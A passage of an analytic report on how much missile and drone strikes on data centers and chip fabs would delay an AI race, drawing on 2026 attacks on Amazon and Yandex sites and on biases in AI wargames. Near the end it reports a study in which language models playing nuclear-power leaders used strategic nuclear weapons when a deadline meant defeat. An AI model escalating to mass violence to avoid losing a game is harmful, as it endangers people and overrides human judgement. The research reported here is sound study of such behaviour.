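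Some made-up shares show how that can happen. Suppose the leading American company has 20 of every 100 units of the country's compute. The author assumes that serving customers takes up 37% of the leading laboratory's compute, leaving about 13 units for research. If an attacker destroys 90% of the country's compute, the company's research has 1.3 units left without pooling, but with pooling it gets nine of the ten surviving units, or about 70% of what it had. If the attacker destroys only half of the country's compute, pooling gives the company 45 units, more than three times its original research budget.

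A strike on the supply chain alone leaves all the installed chips available to be pooled. The author calls such weak attacks "involuntary industrial policy" and gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that frightens the US government into giving its leading laboratory more compute than it would otherwise have had.

In practice, pooling would be slower and less complete than this. The chips are of different types and spread across many buildings, and the government would have to take them from companies that are using them. Pooling also works only once, because all later growth has to come from new chips.

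The fears that would lead one government to strike might already have led its rival to pool its compute. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, China will likely concentrate its chips in clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one of its laboratories can nearly match American ones in training. If a country has already pooled its compute before a strike, it can't make up for the loss by pooling, so the strike regains much of its effect.

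### If the defender stops building

The author assumes that the defender will spend whatever it takes to keep to its original schedule, but admits that investors and insurers might hold back. In the example above, if the attack deters half of the planned additions, the delay to the fourfold milestone rises from three months to about eleven, so lost investment could delay the defender more than the physical damage.

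*The Compute Coalition*, from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, estimates that in peacetime a one-year delay in starting operation would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. An investor could survive that, but if the building were destroyed, private money would probably return only with a government guarantee or effective air defences. The author thinks a government might well pay, because a facility important enough to bomb would also be important enough to fund.

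Growth might also slow without any attack. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes significant challenges in adding enough US power generation to sustain the current growth of AI data centers. With slower growth, lost chips would take longer to replace. If the stock in the example grew 1.5-fold each year rather than 2.3-fold, destroying 90% of it would delay the fourfold milestone by six months instead of three.

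### If software progress needs new chips

The estimates disagree most about software. In an "intelligence explosion", which Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, algorithms advance so quickly that a shortage of chips only postpones the result. The three-year ceiling on the delay from a late attack depends on algorithms advancing this quickly.

Whitfill and colleagues assume the opposite. They forecast the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves only as fast as laboratories can run experiments. Neither human nor AI labour ever limits progress. Since both compute and horizons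 grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the horizon.

They then apply this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AIs that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and those that do so 80% of the time arrive seven years later than the trend implies. These delays come from slower spending growth alone, and they are longer than any the strike model gives for a late attack.

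The two results are closer than they look, because the slowdown in the forecast is permanent, while a struck country eventually rebuilds. Both approaches imply that destroying data centers once does little lasting damage if chip deliveries continue, since compute returns to its old path and most research happens on recent chips. They differ on attacks that stop the supply of new chips. Whitfill and colleagues' equations imply that progress would then fade within months or a little longer, whereas if an intelligence explosion were already under way, the laboratory could finish it with the chips it has.

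As a test, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but used different amounts of training compute. Horizons rose with compute in a similar way in both families, and one common slope explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently the developers had used the compute. The researchers do not consider this decisive, since it covers only two families and the gains seemed to level off at the highest levels of compute. The length of a delay depends on whether algorithms would keep improving if a laboratory's supply of chips froze, and the test can't show this because it holds algorithms fixed.

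METR's view lies in between. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of horizons "somewhat", and that more investment in algorithms will partly make up for this. It also predicts substantial automation of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for AIs that can do month-long tasks. A strike before that point might therefore cause a longer delay than one after it.

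The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a rougher rule, equating a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. Destroying 90% of a rival's compute cuts it tenfold, so an attacker who could hold the rival at that level might gain a similar lead. A single strike should gain less, because the rival could start rebuilding right away.

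### The war around the strike

All these calculations remove chips and hold everything else constant. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models attacks on compute only, with no engineers killed and no wider war. Including the missing harms would mostly lengthen the estimated delays. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) notes that a war could also destroy power plants, fuel supplies, the few factories that make lithography tools, and the demand that pays for new chips. It argues that losing the thousands of AI experts who live in a few cities would plausibly set progress back by years. Its overall forecast was extremely sceptical about AI, but these harms don't depend on that forecast.

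Insurance Journal (2026) reports estimates that a war over Taiwan would cut American GDP by 6.6% and Chinese GDP by 11% in the first year. South Korea, whose companies make much of the memory in AI chips, would lose 23%. A government that planned to keep racing despite the sabotage would have to finance record construction during a depression. But wartime governments often find money for weapons they think will decide the war, and they might treat AI as one.

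How long chip production would take to recover is also very uncertain. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that global production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. With 20 months of lost supply, the delays would resemble those in the example. A 15-year loss would eliminate any project that didn't already have its chips. The essay calls for proper modelling of how fast American and Chinese production would each recover, because it isn't clear which country would end up ahead. China depends on Taiwanese chips too, and the United States would still have TSMC's Arizona plant and whatever Intel could make.

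The essay also describes how fabs could be attacked early even if nobody has a reason to attack them over AI. A war over Taiwan might start for older reasons, before either government takes AGI seriously. When the essay appeared, the prediction market Manifold gave about a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. Such a war could destroy the fabs when, according to the strike model, losing them causes the most delay.

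### What would have to be true first

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* predicts that China would try quieter methods before missiles. But every cyberattack exposes the flaw it used, and after a few of them American companies might disconnect their most important clusters from outside networks and screen their staff properly. China could also restrict rare earths, but in the paper's view the United States could replace them with supplies from Australia, Canada and its own mines. China might then seek a deal, persuade itself that superintelligence isn't so dangerous, or consider force.

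The author sets three conditions for force to become politically possible. First, it must be obvious to the Chinese government, perhaps through espionage, that the United States is on the verge of superintelligence. Second, the government must believe that superintelligence would let the United States disempower China, for example by overcoming its nuclear deterrent, and that Washington would use that power aggressively. Third, it must be willing to accept American retaliation, which means thinking a world war or nuclear war sufficiently unlikely.

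China would probably meet the condition about knowledge. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the United States could hardly hide such a project because China can monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. China's leaders might still not believe the project is important. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, considers it debatable whether Xi Jinping and other leaders think AGI is imminent, but argues that rapid American progress, export controls and heated rhetoric could convince them.

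Accepting retaliation is harder because the attack would have to be large. If a handful of explosions could delay the United States by several years, China might use insiders, describe the attack as a limited action and offer talks at the same time. But the author estimates that a multi-year delay would take several dozen targets, each of which could contain several buildings or power connections. Even that estimate may be too low. So much American compute is outside the largest sites that destroying 90% of it would probably take more targets, unless the industry becomes more concentrated.

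China would also have more targets to hit than the United States, and its armed forces are less able to reach across an ocean. Because China would lose smuggled chips and probably face an American counterstrike as well, the author considers a pre-emptive Chinese strike almost infeasible.

The first condition also fits badly with the model's results, because Beijing could be sure its rival was close only after the best time to strike the fabs had passed.

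The years gained might be bad for the attacker too. A country that has just been bombed is unlikely to treat the attacker generously if it wins. It would also have strong reasons to move its projects into hardened sites under military control and build AI that could defeat the next attack, while most researchers would want the extra time used for safety work.

The author mentions another possible attacker, a nuclear-armed country with no AI infrastructure of its own. Its leader might threaten both the American and Chinese projects to gain time to negotiate while the country still has some leverage. The country would risk retaliation like any other attacker, but it would have no data centers to lose.

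## Physical evidence from attacked data centers and interrupted fabs

Anyone modeling a strike on compute has to assume how much an attack destroys and how soon the owner recovers. Two wars in 2026 provided real cases for checking those assumptions. Iran hit American-owned data centers in the Gulf from March, and Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centers in September and October. The cases are poor evidence about when a government would strike over AI, because no attacker in either war was trying to stop a rival's AGI, but they are better evidence about damage and repair, which game facilitators have mostly had to guess.

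### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated across the region. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS). Drones directly hit two in the United Arab Emirates, and one landed near the third, in Bahrain. WTOP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes AWS as saying that the strikes caused structural damage, disrupted power and led to water damage from firefighting.

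AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", located some distance apart so that customers can keep running if one fails. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the attack knocked out two of the UAE's three zones. This separation protects well against accidents, which rarely affect two zones on the same day, but an attacker can deliberately target two.

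*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported outages at banks and payment services. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* calls the damage moderate and the disruption extensive, while the Associated Press called the disruption localized and limited. The descriptions probably differ because they rest on different comparisons. The drone strikes caused a serious problem for a bank in Dubai, but they did not take down services worldwide, as earlier software faults at AWS had.

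AWS told its customers to move their work to other regions. *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Verdict) describes another reported strike in Bahrain on 1 April. *Data Center Warfare* (Vogt and Kollars, 2026) reports that an attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai around the same time. On 21 July, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site with cruise missiles. *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) noted that the claim lacked independent confirmation. But *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) cites satellite images of extensive damage at the site, and counts at least five data centers that Iran or the United States had attacked by August.

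In mid-September, six and a half months after the first drone strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes the company as saying that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and expected to update its Bahrain customers in early 2027, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*.

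This long outage is a poor guide to how long an AI project would stay offline. Bahrain came under fire again while Amazon was trying to recover, so nobody can separate the effects of the March attack from those of later attacks. Amazon could also serve displaced customers elsewhere, and it had committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. A government whose leading project had lost its main cluster would have a much stronger reason to hurry.

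### Iran's reasons and the replies

The IRGC said it attacked the Bahrain site because Amazon supports the US military. According to *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), no public information shows whether the sites were contributing to military operations. An Air Force contractor told the news site DefenseScoop that AWS keeps classified and sensitive government work in the United States, though the Gulf sites might have held contractors' data.

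Iran gave two reasons for the July strike. A Telegram post cited Amazon's services to American military intelligence, according to Goldman. Iranian media described it as retaliation for an American attack on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear plant, according to Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026). Vogt and Kollars think Iran also wanted to punish American companies and their Gulf customers, and to warn of worse if its demands were not met.

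Iran's data centers were also attacked. On 11 March a strike hit one in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for the IRGC and the army. It disrupted soldiers' pay and, at least for a time, online banking. CSIS does not name the attacker. UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, relaying Bloomberg, attributes attacks on IRGC-linked data centers in Tehran to the United States and Israel, and Goldman describes an American strike on an Iranian data center as a response to Iran's attacks. If these accounts are right, each side had struck the other's data centers within two weeks.

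Also on 11 March, an IRGC-affiliated outlet published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, including sites of Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Google, Nvidia and Oracle. The IRGC threatened American technology firms again around the end of the month. Vogt and Kollars count eighteen companies that Iran declared legitimate targets.

The lists somewhat resemble the public warnings that Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to give. Iran had already shown that it would carry out such threats, and the reported hits on Amazon and Oracle came within weeks. The fighting still continued until the two governments signed a memorandum in June, and it had resumed by July. But a few commercial buildings matter little in a war of that size, and a government might react very differently to a threat against a project that it expects will give it superintelligence.

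In the CSIS commentary, Emily Harding proposes that the United States announce it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the country itself. She would keep the list of protected companies vague and answer the first violation with decisive force. The proposal matters for an AI race because American compute is spreading abroad. OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco are partners in Stargate UAE, a campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. An attacker could damage that campus, or the fabs in Taiwan, without striking American soil, and might expect a milder response than it would get for a missile in Texas. Harding's policy would remove that expectation if attackers believed it, but it would also commit the United States to fight over buildings in other countries.

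The UAE is considering dispersing Stargate's facilities across the country, putting some underground, using blast-resistant concrete and adding drone and missile interceptors, according to a Reuters report cited by BolNews. These changes would cost more and might take longer, but they wouldn't cancel the project. Private investors seem more nervous. A broker at Marsh told Goldman that some clients were thinking twice about going ahead and that some insurers did not want to cover certain risks. The strike models in which the defender keeps building on schedule therefore look more plausible for a rich government than for the companies that own most of the chips.

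### Russia, Ukraine and three supercomputers

The strikes closest to an attack on AI hardware came in October. Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers in September had cut off internet access for 100,000 households, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). Ukrainian drones then hit three data centers of Yandex, a Russian search and cloud company, on 8, 9 and 11 October, a Sberbank data center on the 14th, and one serving the social network VKontakte on the 18th. The next night a Russian ballistic missile destroyed a data center of the Ukrainian telecoms company Datagroup, which said it could not restore operations there, according to NV's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026). In mitk.am's Armenian article *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր*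 (2026), an unnamed senior official says the Ukrainians wanted to show the Russians that both sides could attack data centers.

Two of the Yandex sites housed the company's three supercomputers, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*. Yandex trains language models on these machines, which are modest by frontier standards. They use Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100.

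The condition of Yandex's three supercomputers is disputed. Specialists cited in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) thought fire and smoke had probably seriously damaged all three. They expected cleaning to take months and replacing ruined chips to take years, because Russia has trouble buying the hardware. Eleven days later, Yandex announced that all three were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). The specialists were judging from outside, and Yandex has reasons to play down its losses. No independent inspection appears to have settled the matter.

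According to Yandex, Ukraine hit both sites that held the company's supercomputers but destroyed none of the machines. They were still out of use for a while. In a statement on 26 October, eighteen days after the first strike, Yandex was still discussing when they would be back online, as quoted in The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). A model that counts destroyed chips would record no loss, while a facilitator who counts damaged buildings might rule that Russia had lost its best AI hardware. Both would miss the temporary loss of computing power. A cluster of 100,000 chips would be much harder to move, since the owner would need another site with enough power to run it.

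Most experts predicted that repairing the data centers would take months, if not years, according to Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), another Associated Press report. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reports that Yandex had restored its key services by the end of October. It opened a replacement cloud zone in 13 days, which usually takes months. By 10 November it had recovered 97.16% of its cloud customers' data. It gave up on the rest because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026).

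Yandex recovered its services much faster than Amazon recovered its Gulf sites, perhaps because it could not simply send its customers abroad. Russian policy requires companies to store data in Russia. This is some support for the view that a determined defender rebuilds quickly. But Yandex was mostly restoring payments, maps and files, and it had three other data centers to work with, so its recovery is weaker evidence of how quickly a defender could replace thousands of advanced chips under sanctions.

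The Russian government also issued a decree on 2 November requiring commercial data center operators to reserve 10% of their capacity for approved services that must survive attacks and internet shutdowns, according to Vedomosti. In the strike model, a government under attack gives nearly all of its surviving compute to one AI laboratory, whereas Russia set capacity aside for essential services. A country that believed it was months from superintelligence might favor the laboratory, but it would still have to decide which banks and hospitals would lose computing capacity.

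### How long a fab stays down

For fabs, the most useful evidence comes from accidents and natural disasters, and recovery times vary widely with the kind of damage. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC reported that it had recovered more than 70% of its machines within ten hours. Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, lost power in a winter storm in February 2021 and was nearly back to normal by about the end of March. In March 2021, a fire burned a small part of a clean room at Renesas's chip plant in Naka, Japan. The plant restarted production after about four weeks and needed about three months to return to full capacity.

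All these plants kept their buildings, staff and most of their machines, whereas the owner of a destroyed plant has to start again. TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto, Japan, took about two years and eight months from the start of construction in 2022 to mass production in late 2024. It was built in peacetime with large subsidies, and it makes older kinds of chip. Replacing several leading fabs after a war would probably take longer, because their owners would all want the same lithography machines at once and many of the engineers would be dead, displaced or cut off by a front line. The estimate of 20 months for other firms to catch up with TSMC looks optimistic by comparison, unless those firms could expand plants they already have.

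If a facilitator rules that a missile "hit TSMC," the lost production could vary widely. A rival would lose at most about three months of one plant's output from damage like that of the Naka fire, while the multi-year loss in the strike model occurs only if the attacker destroys nearly all the leading plants.

### Whether Taiwan would disable its own plants

An invasion of Taiwan could stop chip production even if no missile hit a fab, because Taiwan might disable the plants itself. Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, assume the fabs survive the fighting and consider how Taiwan could keep its chip industry out of Chinese hands.

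Taiwan could threaten to demolish its fabs. It would have to make the threat before China had committed its forces, and carry it out if the invasion went ahead. Yadav and Reason doubt that this would deter China, because the Chinese Communist Party cares much more about Taiwan than about its chips. As a made-up example, suppose China's leaders value the island at 100 and working fabs at another 20, and expect losses of 70 from a war. Invading is worth 50 to them if they capture the fabs intact and 30 if the fabs are destroyed, so they invade either way. The threat would change their decision only if they expected losses between 100 and 120, in which case they would already be close to deciding against an invasion.

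Carrying out the threat would also hurt Taiwan more than anyone. It would lose a central part of its economy, and Japan's experience since the 1990s suggests that a country that loses its lead in chips struggles to regain it. Beijing could tell the Taiwanese public that it had tried to save an industry that "separatists" chose to destroy. With fewer chips at stake, the United States would have less practical reason to fight for the island. If Washington recommended demolition, Taipei might reasonably infer that American help would be limited.

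Yadav and Reason find quiet sabotage more credible, though only as a last resort. Taiwanese staff would damage key equipment subtly enough that the plants looked intact but could not work. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said similarly in 2022 that China might capture the golden hen but would get no golden eggs from it. An occupier would already struggle to run the plants without foreign suppliers, and sabotage would make this harder. Taiwan could also evacuate its most important engineers, but Yadav and Reason consider this unlikely. Someone would have to identify the irreplaceable people correctly, and those people would have to be willing to come back.

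Sabotage and bombing would look much the same to an American AI company at first, since no chips would arrive in either case. But if the invasion failed, engineers who had sabotaged their own machines would know what they had done, and could probably repair them sooner than anyone could rebuild a bombed plant.

### Defence and legal status

Data centers have guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders, but these don't stop missiles. Philip Wray, who heads property cover at the insurer MSIG USA, told Goldman that owners can do little to harden data centers because they are effectively giant warehouses. *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports some cheaper measures, such as protective screens around exposed equipment, overhead netting and sensors that detect approaching drones. But aviation law usually forbids private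 owners to jam or shoot down drones without official permission, so an owner who detects one may be unable to act.

That leaves air defence to governments, which have too little of it. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told the Associated Press that Russia is a big country without enough air defence to cover it. A few very large campuses would be easier to surround with interceptors than hundreds of scattered sites, but an attacker who got through would destroy much more.

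Dispersal works very well for ordinary cloud services. A Russian attack on 23 September destroyed the Kyiv data center of MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company, but only about one customer in twenty was affected, because MiroHost had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. An AI developer could protect a finished model the same way, but not its ability to train the next one, because a spare training cluster costs as much as the original, and any company that owned one would already be using it.

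The law of war offers data centers only partial protection. Under the Geneva Conventions, an attacker may treat a site as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The legal expert Kubo Mačák told reporters that a data center might qualify if the attacker knew it stored military intelligence or powered military AI tools. According to mitk.am, Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, thinks the strikes on Russian data centers probably broke international humanitarian law.

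Most cases are hard to judge because one building may serve both an army and a food delivery app. UNIDIR argues that backups elsewhere do not change the assessment of military advantage, so a company can't make an attack on its site unlawful by copying the data. States must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians from attacks, which might mean separating military work from civilian sites. Because cloud services cross borders, an army's computing may sit in a neutral country, which gives its enemy a reason to widen the war.

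A training cluster for superintelligence would be an even harder case. If the armed forces already used the developer's models, the site might count as a military objective in wartime. But a government that bombed it to prevent a future AI from dominating the world would be relying on an advantage that did not yet exist, and the legal test concerns "the circumstances ruling at the time". In peacetime the attacker would also need an exception to the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, and would probably claim self-defence against an unfinished weapon.

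## Whether the rules of the games made strikes look easier than they are

The attacks on Amazon and Yandex in 2026 had messy results that took weeks or months to become clear, but a game's facilitator has a minute or two to decide what a player's attack achieves. If the rules or the facilitator's habits favour the attacker, players learn that strikes work and order more of them. Some of the violence in the games would then come from the designers' choices rather than the situation.

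A rule can favour the attacker by making a strike easy to order, or by making it do more damage than it would in reality. The two effects need separate checks, because some of the rules that make strikes easy to order also make them weaker.

### Which rules are public

The designers of Intelligence Rising have published the length of a round, the number of policy actions, the scores, and how dice settle an action. They have not published how much "talent" (the score for AI capacity) a successful strike removes, how long the loss lasts, or whether a team can hide or protect its laboratories. The AI Futures Project has published less. Its organisers describe the starting position, the length of a turn, and a facilitator who rolls dice when a result is uncertain. Their game may have no written rule for strikes. Claims about how either game treats damage and repair are therefore inferences from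 accounts of play.

Without a written rule, the result depends on who is running the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the stories in Intelligence Rising rely on the facilitators' background knowledge. One facilitator, James Fox, helped run 19 of the 43 games, and another, Ross Gruetzemacher, helped run 15. New facilitators come from the professional networks of existing ones, which limits their diversity. Nothing suggests that Fox favored attackers, but if he did, that would have affected up to 44% of the games.

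### What it costs to order a strike

A Chinese attack on several dozen American sites would require months of intelligence work, missiles and submarines in position, and commanders willing to attack a nuclear power. In Intelligence Rising, a team writes down one action and uses some hard power, and the facilitator rolls a few dice. This makes a strike much too easy to order. In the California game, China's player used three points of hard power and did not have to persuade any generals.

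The limit of two actions per team every two years partly offsets this. An attack uses half of what a government can do in that time, whereas a real government can fight a war and deal with unemployment at once. The limit probably deters some attacks in the middle of the game, but it has much less effect on the last turn, when a player has nothing to save the action for.

Points and dice may also make an attack feel less serious, because a score such as "three points of hard power" leaves out the people working in the data center. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of how language models make military targeting decisions, argues that a simulation's level of abstraction can influence how much moral judgement it involves. The argument is plausible, but it comes from earlier writing on wargames, not from an experiment that varied the abstraction.

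Attackers in the games also seem to know where their targets are. No published account describes a player who had to find a data center before hitting it. This bias is small while the biggest campuses are easy to see, but a game set several years ahead should probably allow for hidden or dispersed sites.

### One score for people and machines

Intelligence Rising combines researchers, data and compute into one talent score. Suppose a team has six units of talent, three from researchers and three from chips, and a missile strike destroys every chip. The team can still roll three dice for its final project. If it needs at least one five or six, its chance of success falls from about 91% to about 70%. A real laboratory with all its researchers and no chips could not train anything, so the game makes this strike look far too weak.

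After a partial loss, a real government could make up for much of the damage by pooling the surviving chips in its leading laboratory. A talent score gives players no obvious way to do this, so the laboratory loses points. The single score probably makes moderate strikes look stronger than they are and nearly complete ones look weaker. The designers later added a separate mechanism for compute, which may have fixed some of this, but their published accounts do not include its details.

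The rules on repair are harder to judge. In the early rules that Avin and colleagues describe, players' actions can change how much talent each organisation has, so a struck team could presumably use an action to rebuild. The team would then have one less action for its other goals, whereas in reality chips that the country ordered before the attack would keep arriving. If facilitators applied the rule that way, it favoured the attacker. The AI Futures game "Optimal China" seems to have handled this better. Taiwan's monthly chip production mattered more after the missile strikes, so the facilitator must have kept new chips coming.

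### Two rules for the same attack

A busy facilitator could easily improvise a rule under which one successful roll permanently halves a rival's AI capacity, though no organiser is known to use such a rule.

Suppose the facilitator instead treats the rival's compute as 30 equal sites and gives the attacker an 80% chance of destroying each one. The attacker destroys 24 sites on average, and all 30 in only about one attempt in 800 (0.8³⁰ is about 0.0012). Complete failure is even rarer. In about 96% of attempts, the attacker destroys between 20 and 28 sites.

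If the rival's compute would otherwise have doubled every nine months and new chips keep arriving on schedule, then under the recovery formula its compute returns to its old level after 9 × log₂(1.8) months, or a little under eight. Recovery takes nine months even if all 30 sites are destroyed. The table compares the two rules by the rival's capacity as a share of what it would have had without the attack.

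| Time since the attack | One successful roll halves capacity for good | 24 of 30 sites destroyed, new chips keep arriving |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 50% | 20% |
| 9 months | 50% | 60% |
| 18 months | 50% | 80% |
| 24 months | 50% | 87% |

For about six months, the site-by-site attack hurts the rival more than the halving rule does. After that it hurts less, and by the end of a two-year round the rival has nearly caught up to where it would have been without the attack. The halving rule would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of a strike in Intelligence Rising, where rounds last two years, but understate it in an AI Futures game that ends three months after the strike.

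The halving rule can also be roughly right for a different reason. If the attack permanently deters half of the rival's planned construction, the rival would have only about 45% of its expected capacity after two years, even though its old sites were a small part of that capacity. So the result depends mainly on whether anyone keeps paying for new data centers after the first ones are destroyed, and the evidence from the Gulf is mixed.

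Rolling separately for each of the 30 sites assumes that the strikes succeed or fail independently, which is also doubtful. If American air defences turned out to be much better than China expected, most of the sites would survive together, and a single roll would describe the uncertainty better. The attacker also needs to know where the sites are. If it can't find ten of the 30, it destroys 16 on average, and the rival recovers in under six months.

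A two-year round hides most of the recovery from a strike unless the facilitator restores the lost capacity before the next round. This matters less for fabs, since replacing a leading plant takes more than two years. But long rounds also limit the attacker. In the strike calculations, by far the most effective campaign destroyed new chips every month as they came online, which a team with two actions every two years can't do.

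### Starting late and stopping early

AI Futures games start so late that force is one of the few things that can still work. The late start also makes a strike on data centers more effective in the games, because a recovery of nearly eight months uses up most of the nine months the players had in "Optimal China". The late start is a bias only if real governments would become alarmed earlier than the games assume.

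Ending a game early removes the threat of retaliation, and game theorists have shown that cooperation between rational players can unravel when they know which round is the last. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, nine without a stated deadline and twelve with one. Claude Sonnet 4 won all of its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. According to Payne, one model seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant that it would lose.

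This suggests that a known ending can change behaviour a lot, but it is weak evidence about people. The deadlines came with different scenarios, which could explain part of the difference, and the players were machines. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a crisis near Taiwan and found that older models agreed with the experts on only about half of the 21 possible actions. It also cites early attempts by the US military to replace human players with computer models, which led to more use of nuclear weapons.

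In Intelligence Rising, hard power rarely played a major role before the last rounds, which looks like the same end-of-game effect. But in those rounds a rival is also about to build transformative AI, so players might use force out of fear, or because the game would end before they faced the consequences. The published record isn't enough to tell which. A game in which the dangerous technology arrived halfway through, with several rounds still to play, would help.

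### Players who already believe in the danger

Most players of these games came from circles worried about AI. Belief in a lasting first-mover advantage made RAND's participants more aggressive, and people who have spent years reading about superintelligence probably hold that belief more often than cabinet members do. This mix of players therefore probably makes strikes look more justified, though it doesn't affect how much damage they do. But people who joined the field to prevent a catastrophe may also be slower than generals to start a war, and nobody appears to have compared the two groups in the same game.

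A designer also could not fill the gap by telling language models to play sceptical officials. Lamparth and colleagues found that their models' choices did not differ significantly even when the simulated players were all supposed to be pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths.

Players also respond to the instructions. For the early, unstructured version of the game, Avin and colleagues advised that about one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely to happen. This is sensible advice for exploring possible futures, since unlikely things do happen. In the current version, four teams each take two actions per round for four rounds, or 32 actions in total. If players followed the same advice, a typical game would include about three unlikely actions, and a surprise attack is the sort that facilitators remember.

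Role-play can still help predict what people in a conflict will do. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which both experts and novices were terrible at forecasting decisions in a conflict when told to imagine themselves in the other person's place. Groups that acted out the roles and dealt with each other did much better. This is a reason to take the runner-up's attacks seriously as a prediction about motives. It is little evidence about whether the attacks would have worked, because the players were predicting how people behave, not how missiles perform.

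### Evidence that the games did not reward attack

Intelligence Rising's facilitators reported that conflict never improved the outcome of a game and that disruptions to chip supply only slowed AI progress. If the rules had simply favoured attackers, striking the leader should often have helped. The rules also penalise war directly through the global stability score.

This is good evidence against a crude bias but doesn't rule out a subtler one. An attack can be bad for the world and still look attractive to the team that orders it, particularly if that team is about to lose. The facilitators who judged the endings had also made the rulings that produced them. If they believed that war over AI would be a disaster, they may have narrated it as one, making strikes look less useful than they are. The most likely combination is that the game made strikes too easy to order but didn't make them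 beneficial, which would explain why so many runners-up attacked and so few endings were better for it.

### How much the person ruling matters

Wargame researchers have long treated the adjudicator's influence as a problem. Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming specialist, argues that adjudicators are "dominant players" rather than impartial controllers, because whoever decides what a move achieves controls the reality that everyone else sees. He recommends analysing their behaviour in the same way as the players'. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reviews this literature and adds an experiment.

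Epstein used 378 player actions from nine games of an exercise about the July 2026 break-in by AI agents at the software company Hugging Face. Players state the odds that their action will work, the adjudicator turns those odds into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die determines the outcome. Epstein kept the actions and die rolls the same and changed only the source of the target, which was the rulebook, an AI that could adjust the rulebook's number, an AI that chose its own number, or the median of four AIs.

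In one example, a player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. An AI ruling freely on the same action set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the action failed. When an AI ruled on all the actions a second time, it changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes if it started from the rulebook's number, and 14% to 16% if it chose its own number.

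The panel of four AIs changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. The changes still had a large effect on particular results. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and every repeat run changed how often it appeared. Another depended on 190 rulings, and only one repeat run changed it, in one game out of nine.

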